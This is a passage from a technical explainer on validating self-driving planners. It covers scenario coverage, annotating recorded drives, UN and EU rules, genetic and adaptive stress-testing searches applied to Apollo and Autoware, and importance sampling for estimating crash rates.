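| 1 in 100,000 | 333,595 | 512,982 |

With 50,000 recordings, a developer could stop looking for types that make up at least 1 in 10,000 scenarios. Types ten times rarer would require about ten times as many recordings. When the unseen type is much rarer than the others, the calculation is almost the same as RAND's. With 0.01 and 1/10,000, RAND's formula gives 46,049, close to the simulated figure. With 1/100,000 instead, it gives about 460,500. Two of Hauer and colleagues' four catalogs came close to 460,500, while the other two gave about 11% more for no obvious reason.

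The 99% figure applies to a single unseen type. If traffic included 1,000 types that each made up 1 in 10,000 scenarios, together they would make up a tenth of all scenarios, and about ten of the types would still be missing after 46,561 recordings. The method also assumes that the recordings are independent samples of the traffic the car will meet. As Hauer and colleagues point out, more data from flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios that are common in the mountains. Three of their four catalogs were fictional, and the other had only six types.

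Even with a complete list of scenario types, the tests may not cover each type well enough. A software update can also reduce coverage even if the scenario files haven't changed. Hauer and colleagues note that a more cautious version of the software may not use a gap that the old one used, so the test no longer contains a lane change.

### Labeling recorded drives

To count the types in a large collection, someone has to label the recordings. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) labeled 90,000 scenes, each 5 to 15 seconds long, from vehicles run by the self-driving company Nuro. They used 68 kinds of conflict from a US study of human driving, including rear-end conflicts and turns across another vehicle's path.

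A mostly automated annotation system labeled 10,000 scenes, but the researchers treated its labels as human labels. They used 8,000 of the scenes to train a large model that reads images and text, and that model labeled the remaining 80,000. They then trained SCOUT, a much smaller network, to reproduce the labels from data that the car's perception software had already calculated.

| | F1 score | Time per scene |
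|---|---|---|
| Large model | 0.84 | 69.4 seconds |
| SCOUT | 0.80 | 7.3 seconds |
| Human annotator | Not measured | 10 to 15 minutes |

The F1 score combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. At these speeds, the large model would take about 72 days to label all 90,000 scenes on one graphics card, and SCOUT would take about eight.

Even a small error rate can hide gaps in coverage. If a kind of conflict never occurred in the 90,000 scenes, but SCOUT wrongly reported it in one of every 1,000 scenes, the total would be 90 examples. A developer should have someone look at the recordings behind the rarest labels.

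How the researchers selected scenes also affects the count. Their software picks out interactions using signals such as deceleration and distance to a collision, so it might miss a car that drives smoothly past a school bus with its stop arm out. The list also leaves out single-vehicle conflicts, such as running off the road.

### From coverage to safety

Suppose a developer reports that a test suite covers 100% of the ODD and that the planner passed every test. These results would show that the planner is safe throughout the ODD only if the list of conditions used to measure coverage includes everything that matters, the tests run under each condition represent the untested cases, and the oracle catches every serious failure. The coverage figure doesn't establish any of these.

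Situations missing from the list are the hardest gap to detect. If nobody thought to include police officers directing traffic by hand, a suite can reach 100% coverage without testing that situation. Adding it to a list of 50 reduces coverage from 100% to 98%, so the score falls as the developer learns more about what the car will face. Merging two items that the suite hasn't covered would raise the score without any new tests. A coverage figure therefore means little without the list, and comparisons between companies require a common list.

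High coverage may also do little to find faults. Proma and Alexander (2023) deliberately put faults into a self-driving system and tested it at an intersection in varied conditions. Tests chosen to cover different situations were no better at detecting the faults than random tests. Proma and Alexander examined only one version of situation coverage, so other measures might do better. Still, spreading tests evenly over a list of situations helps only if the list separates those that cause failures from those that don't.

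Coverage is more useful for showing what a suite lacks than for showing that it is complete. For example, by counting the Val14 scenarios that require a lane change, researchers could have seen that PDM-Closed's high score didn't mean it could change lanes. Similarly, if a suite has no construction zones, its results are not evidence that the planner will respect a closed lane. A developer can fix that gap by adding scenarios, but can't tell from 100% coverage what to add next.

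### What regulators ask for

Regulators want evidence from scenario tests, but they have mostly avoided setting a single numerical target. The international standard ISO 34502, published in 2022, provides a framework for scenario-based safety evaluation. It is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it.

In the European Union, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers to document that an automated driving system is "free of unreasonable safety risks" in the relevant scenarios. It sets parameters for traffic scenarios, along with criteria for judging whether the manufacturer's safety concept addresses them and whether its simulation results are credible. A 2026 amendment, made to prepare for approving unlimited numbers of cars with automated valet parking, adds technical requirements for these systems, including safety validation in selected scenarios. It also extends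 the rules beyond vehicles that a person can also drive and brings some definitions into line with the UN's work.

The UN's vehicle standards forum approved regulations for fully autonomous driving on June 24, 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for such driving. One of the two documents is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries have to write into their own laws. The other is a UN Regulation for countries that recognize each other's vehicle approvals, and it was not yet in force in early December 2026. A notice dated July 30 gives those countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

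Both documents rely on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of the draft Global Technical Regulation by the law firm Sidley, reports that the draft doesn't set a single performance threshold. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reports in *ADS* (2026) that manufacturers must combine virtual tests, track tests and real-world driving, and keep monitoring the vehicles after release. It also reports that a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting told the UN forum that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

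Under the UN Regulation, assessors also run tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of an April 2026 proposal to clarify the wording, the choice of scenarios depends on the driving feature, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case. The link to the ODD is important because an assessor who chose only from the safety case could miss the same situations that the manufacturer did. Assessors may use simulation for scenarios that the simulator can handle reliably. The UN working group reviewed a draft of more detailed guidance in September 2026 and expects a vote in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

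These rules apply to the whole driving system, so planner tests can be only one part of a safety case.

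## Searching simulations for scenarios where the planner fails

When a test suite samples the possible scenarios evenly, the planner handles most of them easily. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, give the example of an ego vehicle that merges onto a main road at constant speed without checking for traffic. If another car is approaching at the same speed, the two collide only if their distances from the merge point differ by 10 meters or less. If the tester draws that difference at random between −100 and 100 meters, this reckless planner passes 90% of its tests.

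In search-based testing, a program uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next scenario, so after a near miss it tries similar scenarios. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that testers commonly use such searches on single modules as well as on whole driving systems.

The search is an optimization problem. The tester picks the parameters of a scenario, written together as θ, and sets bounds on them. Each run gets a score F(θ) for how safe it was, and the program looks for the parameters with the lowest score:

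$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta \in \Theta} F(\theta), \qquad F(\theta) = \min_t\, d_t(\theta)$$

Here Θ is the set of allowed values and d_t is the ego vehicle's distance from the nearest road user at time t. A tester could use another score instead, such as the robustness score of a traffic rule. For a real planner, F has no explicit formula, so the program has to run a simulation to find each value of F.

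### Two generations by hand

Many of these programs use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of scenarios and makes new ones from the best. Take the logical cut-in from earlier. The ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s, and a car traveling at v (10 to 18 m/s) moves into its lane at a gap of g (10 to 30 meters). Suppose again that the lane change is instantaneous, and that the planner holds its speed for 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² until it matches the other car. In this simple case, a formula can stand in for the simulator:

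$$\text{smallest gap} = g - 0.5\,(20-v) - \frac{(20-v)^2}{8}$$

The search then goes as follows:

1. **Population.** The program draws four scenarios at random.
2. **Simulation and scoring.** It runs each one and records the smallest gap.
3. **Selection.** It keeps the two scenarios with the lowest scores as parents.
4. **Crossover and mutation.** It makes four new scenarios by swapping values between the parents (crossover) or changing one value at random (mutation), and returns to step 2.

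| Scenario | Origin | Speed of other car | Gap at cut-in | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Random | 16 m/s | 28 m | 24.0 m |
| B | Random | 12 m/s | 26 m | 14.0 m |
| C | Random | 17 m/s | 14 m | 11.4 m |
| D | Random | 14 m/s | 22 m | 14.5 m |
| **First generation** | | | | |
| E | B's speed, C's gap | 12 m/s | 14 m | 2.0 m |
| F | C's speed, B's gap | 17 m/s | 26 m | 23.4 m |
| G | B with a new gap | 12 m/s | 21 m | 9.0 m |
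| H | C with a new speed | 15 m/s | 14 m | 8.4 m |
| **Second generation** | | | | |
| I | E with a new speed | 11 m/s | 14 m | Collision |
| J | E with a new gap | 12 m/s | 16 m | 4.0 m |
| K | H with a new speed | 13 m/s | 14 m | 4.4 m |
| L | H with a new gap | 15 m/s | 12 m | 6.4 m |

In the first generation, most of the improvement came from crossover, which combined B's slow car with C's short gap. In the second, the parents, E and H, had the same gap, so swapping values between them could not produce a new scenario.

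The search found a collision within 12 runs, but random testing might have done the same. About 6% of this parameter space ends in a collision, so 12 random runs would have had a 54% chance of including one. A search is more useful when failures are rarer and there are too many parameters to sample well.

In scenario I, the planner could have avoided the crash by braking at 4.3 m/s² instead of 4. If harder crashes also lowered the score, the search would move toward the slowest car and the shortest gap, where the ego vehicle would need to brake at 10 m/s², which few cars can do. A search that keeps lowering the score therefore tends to end up with collisions that no planner could avoid, and testers need one of the avoidability checks described earlier to remove them.

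### AV-Fuzzer and closeness to a collision

The best-known search methods date from 2018 to 2023. They are history by now, but newer tools still use them as a standard of comparison. In 2020, Li, Li and colleagues, in *AV-FUZZER*, applied a genetic search to Apollo 3.5 in a simulator that also generated its sensor data. Their score is the lowest value during the run of

$$\delta = d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{stop}}$$

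where d_safe is how far the ego vehicle can travel before it hits something and d_stop is how far it needs to stop with comfortable braking. If the ego vehicle needs 50 meters to stop and has only 35, δ is −15.

A scenario in AV-Fuzzer is a list of maneuvers for each of the other vehicles, which can change speed, keep their lane or change lanes. Mutation replaces one maneuver, and crossover swaps a whole vehicle between two scenarios. The program also has two features that the search by hand lacked. When it finds a near miss, it pauses the main search and tries many small variations of that scenario. When the scores stop improving, it generates 1,000 random scenarios and restarts from the ones least like those it has already tried.

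Each simulation took an average of 3.6 minutes, so about 330 fit in 20 hours. In that time AV-Fuzzer found 13 violations, all of them crashes, while random testing found one. The researchers sorted the 13 into five types. They then ran the search for another 180 hours and found 46 more violations, all of the same five types, which they took as a sign that the search was saturated. That seems right for their two stretches of road and short list of maneuvers, but nine-tenths of the computing time revealed no new types of violation.

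A more serious problem is that Apollo may not have been at fault in many of the crashes. In one of the five types of crash, a car overtakes Apollo, cuts in at close range and slows down. Li, Li and colleagues count this against Apollo because a human driver would probably have noticed the other driver's intention and braked earlier. Under RSS, the driver who cut in would be responsible. Li, Sifakis and colleagues cite a manual review of 192 AV-Fuzzer collisions that attributed 151 of them, or 79%, to the other vehicles.

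### Searching for variety

One way to reduce duplicates is to reward scenarios that make the ego vehicle do something new. Cheng, Zhou and Xie (2023), in *BehAVExplor*, did this by turning each drive into a string of labels. Their program takes overlapping one-second windows of the drive, calculates statistics such as the average speed in each, and sorts the windows into ten clusters of similar behavior. The distance between two drives is

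$$\text{distance} = \frac{\text{labels that differ} + \text{difference in length}}{\text{length of the longer drive}}$$

For example, if two drives have 100 labels each and differ in 30, the distance is 0.3. If the second drive has 50 more labels because the car got stuck for a while, the distance is 80/150, or 0.53. BehAVExplor keeps a scenario for further mutation if its distance from the earlier drives is more than 0.4, or if it came closer to a violation than the scenario it was made from. It makes small changes to the other vehicles' speeds and positions in scenarios that seem likely to produce violations, and gives the rest new routes.

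The researchers tested Apollo 6.0 in two situations at intersections and two on straight roads, with five 12-hour runs for each. They counted collisions, crossings of forbidden lines and failures to reach the destination as violations, and grouped them by hand. BehAVExplor found 16 kinds of violation. In left turns at an intersection without signals, it found an average of 8.0 kinds per run, compared with 5.8 for AV-Fuzzer and 4.8 for random testing.

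The way a program represents a scenario can also limit how much its scenarios vary. AV-Fuzzer's crossover moves a vehicle from one scenario to another without changing it. In *SCENORITA* (Huai, Almanee and colleagues, 2023), the program can change every property of an obstacle, including its type, size, speed, starting point and destination. It checks each path against the map and keeps sizes and speeds within limits taken from US government sources, which prevents unrealistic obstacles such as a pedestrian walking at 60 km/h. Each scenario has 10 to 30 obstacles, compared with two in AV-Fuzzer.

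In 79,051 tests of Apollo on four maps of California locations, scenoRITA found 1,146 unique violations. Two older tools, AV-Fuzzer and AutoFuzz, found 44 between them. All three check for collisions, but only scenoRITA also has oracles for speeding, unsafe lane changes, fast acceleration and hard braking, which explains much of the gap. scenoRITA also generated five to eight times as many scenarios in the same time.

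scenoRITA removes duplicate violations by automatically clustering those with similar features, so a single fault in the planner can still account for many "unique" violations. For example, a planner that brakes too hard for every pedestrian might do so at different speeds and on different kinds of road, and those violations could fall into different clusters.

### Making sure the planner is to blame

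If the other vehicles drive badly, a search can produce crashes without revealing anything about the planner. Li, Sifakis and colleagues cite a test method that started the other vehicles at random positions and kept them at constant speed. The other vehicles were responsible for all 1,109 accidents it produced.

DoppelTest solves this problem by having Apollo drive every car. Huai, Chen and colleagues described it in 2023 in *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*. DoppelTest reads each car's position from its localization module and reports that car to all the others as an object with a known size, heading and speed. No car needs sensors or perception software, so the test gives the planner perfect inputs. The genetic search varies the routes, the cars' start times, the pedestrians and the traffic lights, and it can add or remove cars.

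If two cars collide when each is driven by a copy of Apollo, at least one copy must have made a mistake. The search found 123 violations, which the researchers sorted into eight types of bug. They submitted a fix for one type, and Apollo's developers accepted it.

The method still produces duplicates. Li, Sifakis and colleagues describe a later analysis in which 52 of 330 DoppelTest scenarios ended in accidents, but only four of the 52 were distinct. The other 48 differed only in objects that had no effect on how the ego vehicle drove. The traffic is also unusual because every driver has the same habits. If Apollo always leaves a large gap before changing lanes, DoppelTest will never show how Apollo responds to a driver who squeezes into a small one.

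*DynNPC* (2024) keeps ordinary simulated vehicles but lets them decide during the run whether to yield, overtake or drive aggressively, based on the traffic lights and the ego vehicle's behavior. This should produce more violations for which the ego vehicle is responsible, and a wider range of drivers than DoppelTest has. However, Li, Sifakis and colleagues argue that designing vehicles that are challenging but always leave the ego vehicle a safe way out is as hard as designing a safe self-driving system. They recommend short scenarios in which the other vehicles have the right of way and obey the rules. A crash in such a test is the planner's fault, provided the tester has checked that the ego vehicle had enough room to stop.

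### Looking for the most likely failure

A search that optimizes only for danger can also produce traffic that would never occur on real roads. AV-Fuzzer could give a vehicle any target speed up to 41 m/s, or almost 150 km/h. Adaptive stress testing addresses this problem by searching for the most likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) presents it as a general method and demonstrates it on an aircraft collision avoidance system.

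At each time step, the program chooses a disturbance, such as a pedestrian speeding up or a sensor reading that is slightly off. Each disturbance a has a probability p, given the current situation s. The program looks for a sequence that ends in failure and has the highest total

$$\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose a car ahead can cause a crash by braking as hard as possible, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. It can also cause one by braking slightly harder than usual in three successive steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The three steps together have a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the program ranks that sequence higher.

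The program learns which disturbances to choose by reinforcement learning, with rewards for choosing likely disturbances and for reaching a failure. It doesn't need to know how the driving system works. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network, found more probable failures than a method based on tree search, and found them more efficiently. An early version had to start over for each starting position. Koren and Kochenderfer removed this requirement in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) and tested the revised version on a car approaching a pedestrian who is crossing the road.

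Likely failures may not be the planner's fault. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing tends to find unavoidable failures and to find the same kinds repeatedly. When they added knowledge about driving to the reward, the search found a wider range of failures.

The AV-Fuzzer paper also tested Apollo with a version of adaptive stress testing, which found five violations in 20 hours, compared with AV-Fuzzer's 13, and only two of the five types of violation even after 200 hours. The paper suggests that the method's reinforcement learning needs many similar situations before it learns much, which takes too long when each simulation lasts minutes. But the comparison counts violations, while adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failures. A developer deciding what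 to fix first may learn more from two likely failures than from five rare ones. However, the ranking of failures by likelihood depends on probabilities the tester assumes, such as how often drivers brake hard, and these may be guesses.

### SafePlanner: using the planner's own code

All of these methods treat the driving system as a black box. They change the traffic without knowing which parts of the planner will run, so many simulations may test the same code. Kim and colleagues instead based SafePlanner on the structure of Apollo's planner.

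The researchers read the code of Apollo 7.0 and listed all 80 transitions the planner can make between its 14 scenes, including staying in the same scene. For example, the planner can go from lane following to a stop sign, but it can't go directly from a stop sign to a traffic light.

The researchers then listed what another vehicle might do. It can be in any of eight positions around the ego vehicle. It can hold its speed, speed up or slow down, and it can cut in, move away or keep its lane. That makes 72 combinations. They removed those that don't apply or that only increase the distance between the vehicles, which left 32.

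Only 30 of the 80 transitions could be tested, because the simulator's map lacked the markings needed for yield signs, parking and dead ends, and some other scenes would have required changes to Apollo's settings. The 712 starting scenarios came from combining the 30 transitions with the 32 behaviors where possible and adding some scenarios that reached new code. A genetic search then varied the other vehicle's position, maneuver and initial speed to produce the full set of 20,635 tests.

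The score combines the average distance to the other vehicle with how far the ego vehicle strays from the center of its lane and how far it turns away from the lane's direction. Using the average distance is questionable because it can hide a brief close approach. If the other vehicle is 40 meters away for 28 seconds and 1 meter away for 2 seconds, the average is 37 meters, so the run looks safer than one in which the ego vehicle stays 20 meters behind the other vehicle throughout.

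Of the 15 root causes behind the 520 hazardous behaviors mentioned earlier, 14 were previously unknown, and only four involved collisions. The other 11 accounted for 407 of the 520 cases. They left the car stuck or kept it from completing its drive, so a search for crashes alone would have missed them.

Three examples show what kinds of fault turned up:

- **A lane change that never happens.** Apollo changes lanes only if the centers of the two lanes are close enough together. The limit is half the width of each lane plus 0.3 meters, which comes to 3.8 meters for lanes 3.5 meters wide. In one place the measured distance was 3.88 meters. Apollo silently gave up on the lane change and couldn't reach its destination.
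- **A stop sign that never clears.** Apollo stops at a stop sign by placing an imaginary wall in front of the car, and only the stop-sign scene can remove it. If the system calculates a new route after the front of the car has crossed the line, the planner selects lane following instead. The wall stays, and so does the car.
- **Comfort before safety.** Apollo reliably detected a stopped vehicle only from about 20 meters away. It needed about 6.5 meters to stop at full braking, but the step that smooths the trajectory prevented full braking, and the car crashed.

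The third example began with late detection, which was possible because SafePlanner runs the whole driving system. A test of the planner alone could reproduce it by adding the stopped vehicle to the object list when that vehicle is 20 meters away.

Kim and colleagues patched four of the causes, including the first two examples. These four accounted for 186 of the 520 cases. The failures disappeared and the researchers saw no side effects, which is good evidence that they had identified the four causes correctly. The remaining causes are harder to fix, since many would require adding features to Apollo or changing the optimization in ways that could disrupt scenarios it already handles.

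The tests ran 83.63% of the functions in the relevant planning code and 63.22% of its decision branches. These percentages exclude code the tests could not reach, code that runs only with different settings, and scenarios the researchers had left out. The creep stage of the unprotected right turn was included in the count but never ran. Apollo skips this stage if the car is moving fast enough after it stops at the line. With the settings used in these tests it always was, so more tests of the same kind would not have run the stage.

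### One system, tested many times

AV-Fuzzer, BehAVExplor, scenoRITA, DoppelTest and SafePlanner all tested Apollo. Apollo had reached version 7.0 by December 2021, according to Tang and colleagues, so the system in the 2026 SafePlanner study was more than four years old. A search designed around Apollo's scenes would need a new analysis for a planner with a different structure. The results also don't measure how often companies' current planners fail.

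DriveFuzz found 30 bugs in two driving systems, Autoware and Behavior Agent, and three more in the CARLA simulator. *Drivora* (2026) provides a common set-up for running search methods on different driving systems. In one demonstration, a system based on a vision-language model, which processes images and text, mistook a speed-limit sign for a stop sign and did not move. In another, several cars running the same software blocked one another. The developers present these only as examples and still plan a systematic comparison of driving systems and search methods.

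It is hard to say which search works best without such comparisons. How AV-Fuzzer compares with random testing, for example, depends heavily on the set-up. The BehAVExplor figures are totals across the study's four situations.

| What the researchers counted | Random testing | AV-Fuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions with Apollo 3.5, in 20 hours | 1 | 13 |
| Collisions with Apollo 6.0, in 48 hours | 22.2 | 26.6 |
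| All violations with Apollo 6.0, in 48 hours | 126.4 | 156.6 |
| Distinct violations with Apollo 6.0, in 48 hours | 20.2 | 21.4 |

In the first study, AV-Fuzzer found 13 times as many collisions as random testing. In the second, it found only about 20% more, and random testing found more distinct violations on one of the straight roads. The two studies used different versions of Apollo and different scenarios. Random testing also generated new maneuvers for every run in the first study, while in the second it made random changes to existing scenarios.

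Computing time can also change the ranking. In a nine-hour comparison, SafePlanner found ten distinct bugs and random testing found four. Random testing found nothing new after three hours, so a shorter experiment would probably have shown a smaller gap. Without the genetic search, SafePlanner found seven bugs, but it was still finding new ones after the full version had stopped doing so. A longer experiment might therefore have narrowed that gap. With totals this small, one lucky run could also make a large difference.

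Researchers often have to alter older tools before they can compare them. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) used DoppelTest without pedestrians and counted only collisions between vehicles, so that all the tools had the same task. The comparison is fair, but it tests a reduced version of DoppelTest. A useful comparison would repeat each search several times, report the number of simulations as well as the hours, and show how many distinct faults each method found throughout the search.

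### When the search finds nothing

If a week-long search finds no failures, the planner may be safe in the scenarios being searched, or the search may have been too short. The AV-Fuzzer paper notes this about its own tool. More time doesn't always help, because the score guiding the search can lead it away from a failure.

In the cut-in example, the search favors slow cars and short gaps. Suppose the planner also has a fault that makes it swerve into a barrier when the gap is between 20.0 and 20.4 meters and the other car is traveling at 17.0 to 17.2 m/s. Nearby scenarios all have large gaps, so their scores don't reveal the fault. The search would discard these scenarios in the first generation or two and might never return to that region. The faulty region makes up only 0.05% of the parameter space, so 1,000 random runs would have about a 39% chance of hitting it.

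Random testing also gives an upper bound on the planner's failure rate. If a planner passes 1,000 independent random runs, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails in less than about 0.3% of the scenarios the random process generates. A search that finds no failure in 1,000 runs gives no such bound, because each run depends on the ones before it and most of them come from a small part of the scenario space.

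A planner that passes the hardest scenarios in a search may still fail easier ones. Li, Sifakis and colleagues tested for this in eight open driving systems and found that five passed a difficult test and then failed an easier version of it. This can happen when a planner chooses between maneuvers. For example, it might wait safely when an approaching car is close, but go when the car is a little farther away and misjudge the time it needs.

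A search also covers only what the tester allowed it to vary. SafePlanner's scenarios had one other vehicle, always traveling in the same direction as the ego vehicle, so even if the search had found no failures, the planner could still have failed around pedestrians or oncoming traffic.

When a search finds no failures, the result is more informative if the developer has first checked that the search can find faults. One way to check is to put several known faults into a copy of the planner and run the same search with the same time limit. If the search finds only half of them, finding nothing in the real planner is weak evidence that it has no faults. If the search finds them all, the evidence is stronger, but only for faults like the ones the developer added.

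## What simulated failures say about real roads

A search can produce hundreds of simulated crashes without showing how dangerous the planner would be in traffic. That depends on how often each failing scenario occurs on real roads and whether the planner would also fail there. Suppose a planner crashes in every simulation of a very sharp cut-in that drivers make once in 10 million miles, and all of those crashes would also happen on the road. It also fails in every simulation of a merge that comes up once in 100,000 miles, but only half of those failures would happen on the road. The merge would still cause about 50 times as many real failures, so the developer should fix it first.

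### Estimating how often a failure would occur

The failure rate during a search does not predict the rate on the road. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks in a simulated cut-in, adding errors to the position it received for the nearest vehicle. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs with random errors, but it crashed in 94.6% of 300 runs when adaptive stress testing chose the errors. The random runs give 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.15%, but only for errors of the assumed size. Warner and colleagues based that size on the largest errors a safety requirement would allow, not on measurements of a real sensor.

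The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to draw scenarios with the frequencies they have in real traffic and count the failures. If each run fails with probability p, the relative error of the estimate after n runs is

$$\text{relative error} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

Estimating the probability of failure per run with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If that probability is 1 in 100,000, this takes about 10 million runs. If each run lasts 30 seconds, one simulator would need nine and a half years.

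Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous scenarios more common and then correcting for it. Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. Let I(x) be 1 if the planner fails and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the failure rate unchanged:

$$p = \sum_x P(x)\,I(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,I(x)$$

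The tester can therefore draw scenarios from q and multiply each failure by the scenario's weight, P(x)/q(x). For example, if a very short gap occurs in 1 of every 1,000 real cut-ins and the tester uses it in half of the runs, each failure at that gap counts as 0.002 of a failure.

In an ideal scheme, the tester would make every failing scenario 10,000 times as common. One run in ten would then fail, and each failure would have a weight of 1/10,000. Since the weights are all equal, the only uncertainty is in the share of runs that fail:

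$$\text{relative error} = \sqrt{\frac{1-0.1}{0.1\,n}} = \sqrt{\frac{9}{n}}$$

For a relative error of 10%, n is 900. Those runs would take seven and a half hours and give the same precision as the 10 million.

### When the weights are poor

The ideal scheme requires the tester to know in advance which scenarios fail. Suppose the planner's failures are split evenly between cut-ins and motorcycles riding between lanes, each with a probability of 5 in a million. The tester thinks only of cut-ins and chooses a q under which cut-in failures occur in one run in ten and motorcycle failures in one run in a million.

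In 900 runs, the tester would almost certainly see no motorcycle failures. The estimate would then be about 5 in a million, half the true rate, even though the apparent error would be only about 10%. If a motorcycle failure did occur, its weight of 5 would raise the estimate to about 560 times the true rate. The average estimate over endless repetitions would be correct, which is all that "unbiased" means in statistics. If q made motorcycle failures impossible, that average would also be wrong.

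Long drives cause another problem, because the weight of a drive is the product of the weights at every time step:

$$w(x) = \prod_k \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

Here u_k is what the other vehicles do at step k, and s_k is the situation at that moment. If the ratio at each step is either 0.8 or 1.2, with equal probability, the average squared weight after 100 steps is about 50, so the tester needs very roughly 50 times as many runs as with equal weights. If the tester alters ten vehicles in this way, that factor rises to about 10¹⁷. A practical scheme therefore has to leave most vehicles unaltered most of the time, which keeps most of the ratios at exactly 1.

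Importance sampling may not settle on an accurate value when the number of tests is strictly limited (*Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity*, 2024). Adapting the sampling to the situation at each step can help. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) presents a method that does this. With relatively few samples, the method's estimates were off by less than 10% on average and varied at most half as much as those of the methods it was compared with.

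More simulation runs can't correct an error in P. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its distribution of cut-ins on 11,701 recorded examples. A type that makes up 1 in 10,000 cut-ins would have a 31% chance of not appearing in a sample of that size. If the fitted distribution gave that type a tenth of its true probability, the type would contribute only a tenth of what it should to the estimated crash rate.

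### Training traffic to cause rare crashes

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used a neural network to choose q. They started with a traffic model based on recordings of human drivers. At each moment, their program identified the vehicle that posed the greatest threat to the ego vehicle and a dangerous maneuver it could make. The network set the probability of that maneuver, and every other vehicle drove normally.

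Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at the related task of causing as many crashes as possible, because almost none of the training data was relevant to a crash. The "dense" version discards the moments when no maneuver by another vehicle would affect the risk of a crash soon afterward. In one highway experiment, this removed 99.78% of the time steps. Feng and colleagues prove that discarding these moments does not change the average training signal and never makes it noisier.

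The researchers also had to control where the training data came from. When the network learned from traffic that it controlled itself, the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. A network that never tries a maneuver can't learn that it causes crashes, so those crashes are missing from the tests, like the motorcycle failures above. To avoid this, the researchers fixed the probability of a dangerous maneuver at 1% throughout training.

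The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
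| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | About 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | About 180,000 times |

In the first setting, the trained traffic raised the crash rate from about 1 in 6 million tests to 1 in 300. If every crash had carried the same weight, about 9,300 tests would have been enough. Because the weights were uneven, about ten times as many were needed, which was still far fewer than without the trained traffic.

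Feng and colleagues report a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times. The upper figure comes from the track tests, which used a simplified traffic model because the full one would have required around 10,000 laps. Nobody drove the 25 million laps used for comparison. The speed-up figures also exclude the simulations needed to train the traffic, although the same trained traffic worked on a second driving model without retraining, with a speed-up of about 1,000 times.

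The track tests used a real car but mainly tested its planner. The other vehicles existed only in a simulator, which sent their positions to the car by radio, so the car's perception software did not have to detect them. The experiments varied the surrounding vehicles and the road layout, but not conditions such as weather. Most importantly, "unbiased" means that the trained traffic gives the same crash rate on average as the ordinary simulated traffic. If the ordinary simulated traffic is unrealistic, the method takes less time but still gives the wrong crash rate for real roads.

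### What has followed

*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, added hazards involving pedestrians, cyclists and construction zones. Each road user's hazard has a triggering condition, a behavior and a probability. For example, a driver who comes within 20 meters of a car that is at least 5 m/s slower might fail to brake. The group's *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) keeps the rule of altering one critical vehicle while the others drive normally.

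Liu and colleagues used TeraSim to test a recent version of Autoware in a simulated copy of Mcity, a test facility at the University of Michigan. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. In a separate set of fixed scenarios, Autoware passed 6 of 14 groups. It had no collisions when other vehicles cut in front of it, though it overreacted in most of those cases. It hit pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk in 79% of cases. The tests also showed that Autoware stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed.

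A car that crashes this often is an easy test for a method designed to measure rare events. With ordinary simulated traffic, 100 crashes would take about 33,000 miles, compared with 33 million at the human crash rate. The study is therefore better evidence about Autoware than about how well the method would work on a planner that rarely crashes. Liu and colleagues also drove two real cars at Mcity, but only to show that such tests are feasible, so the drives can't confirm the simulated crash rate.

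### From the simulator to a test track

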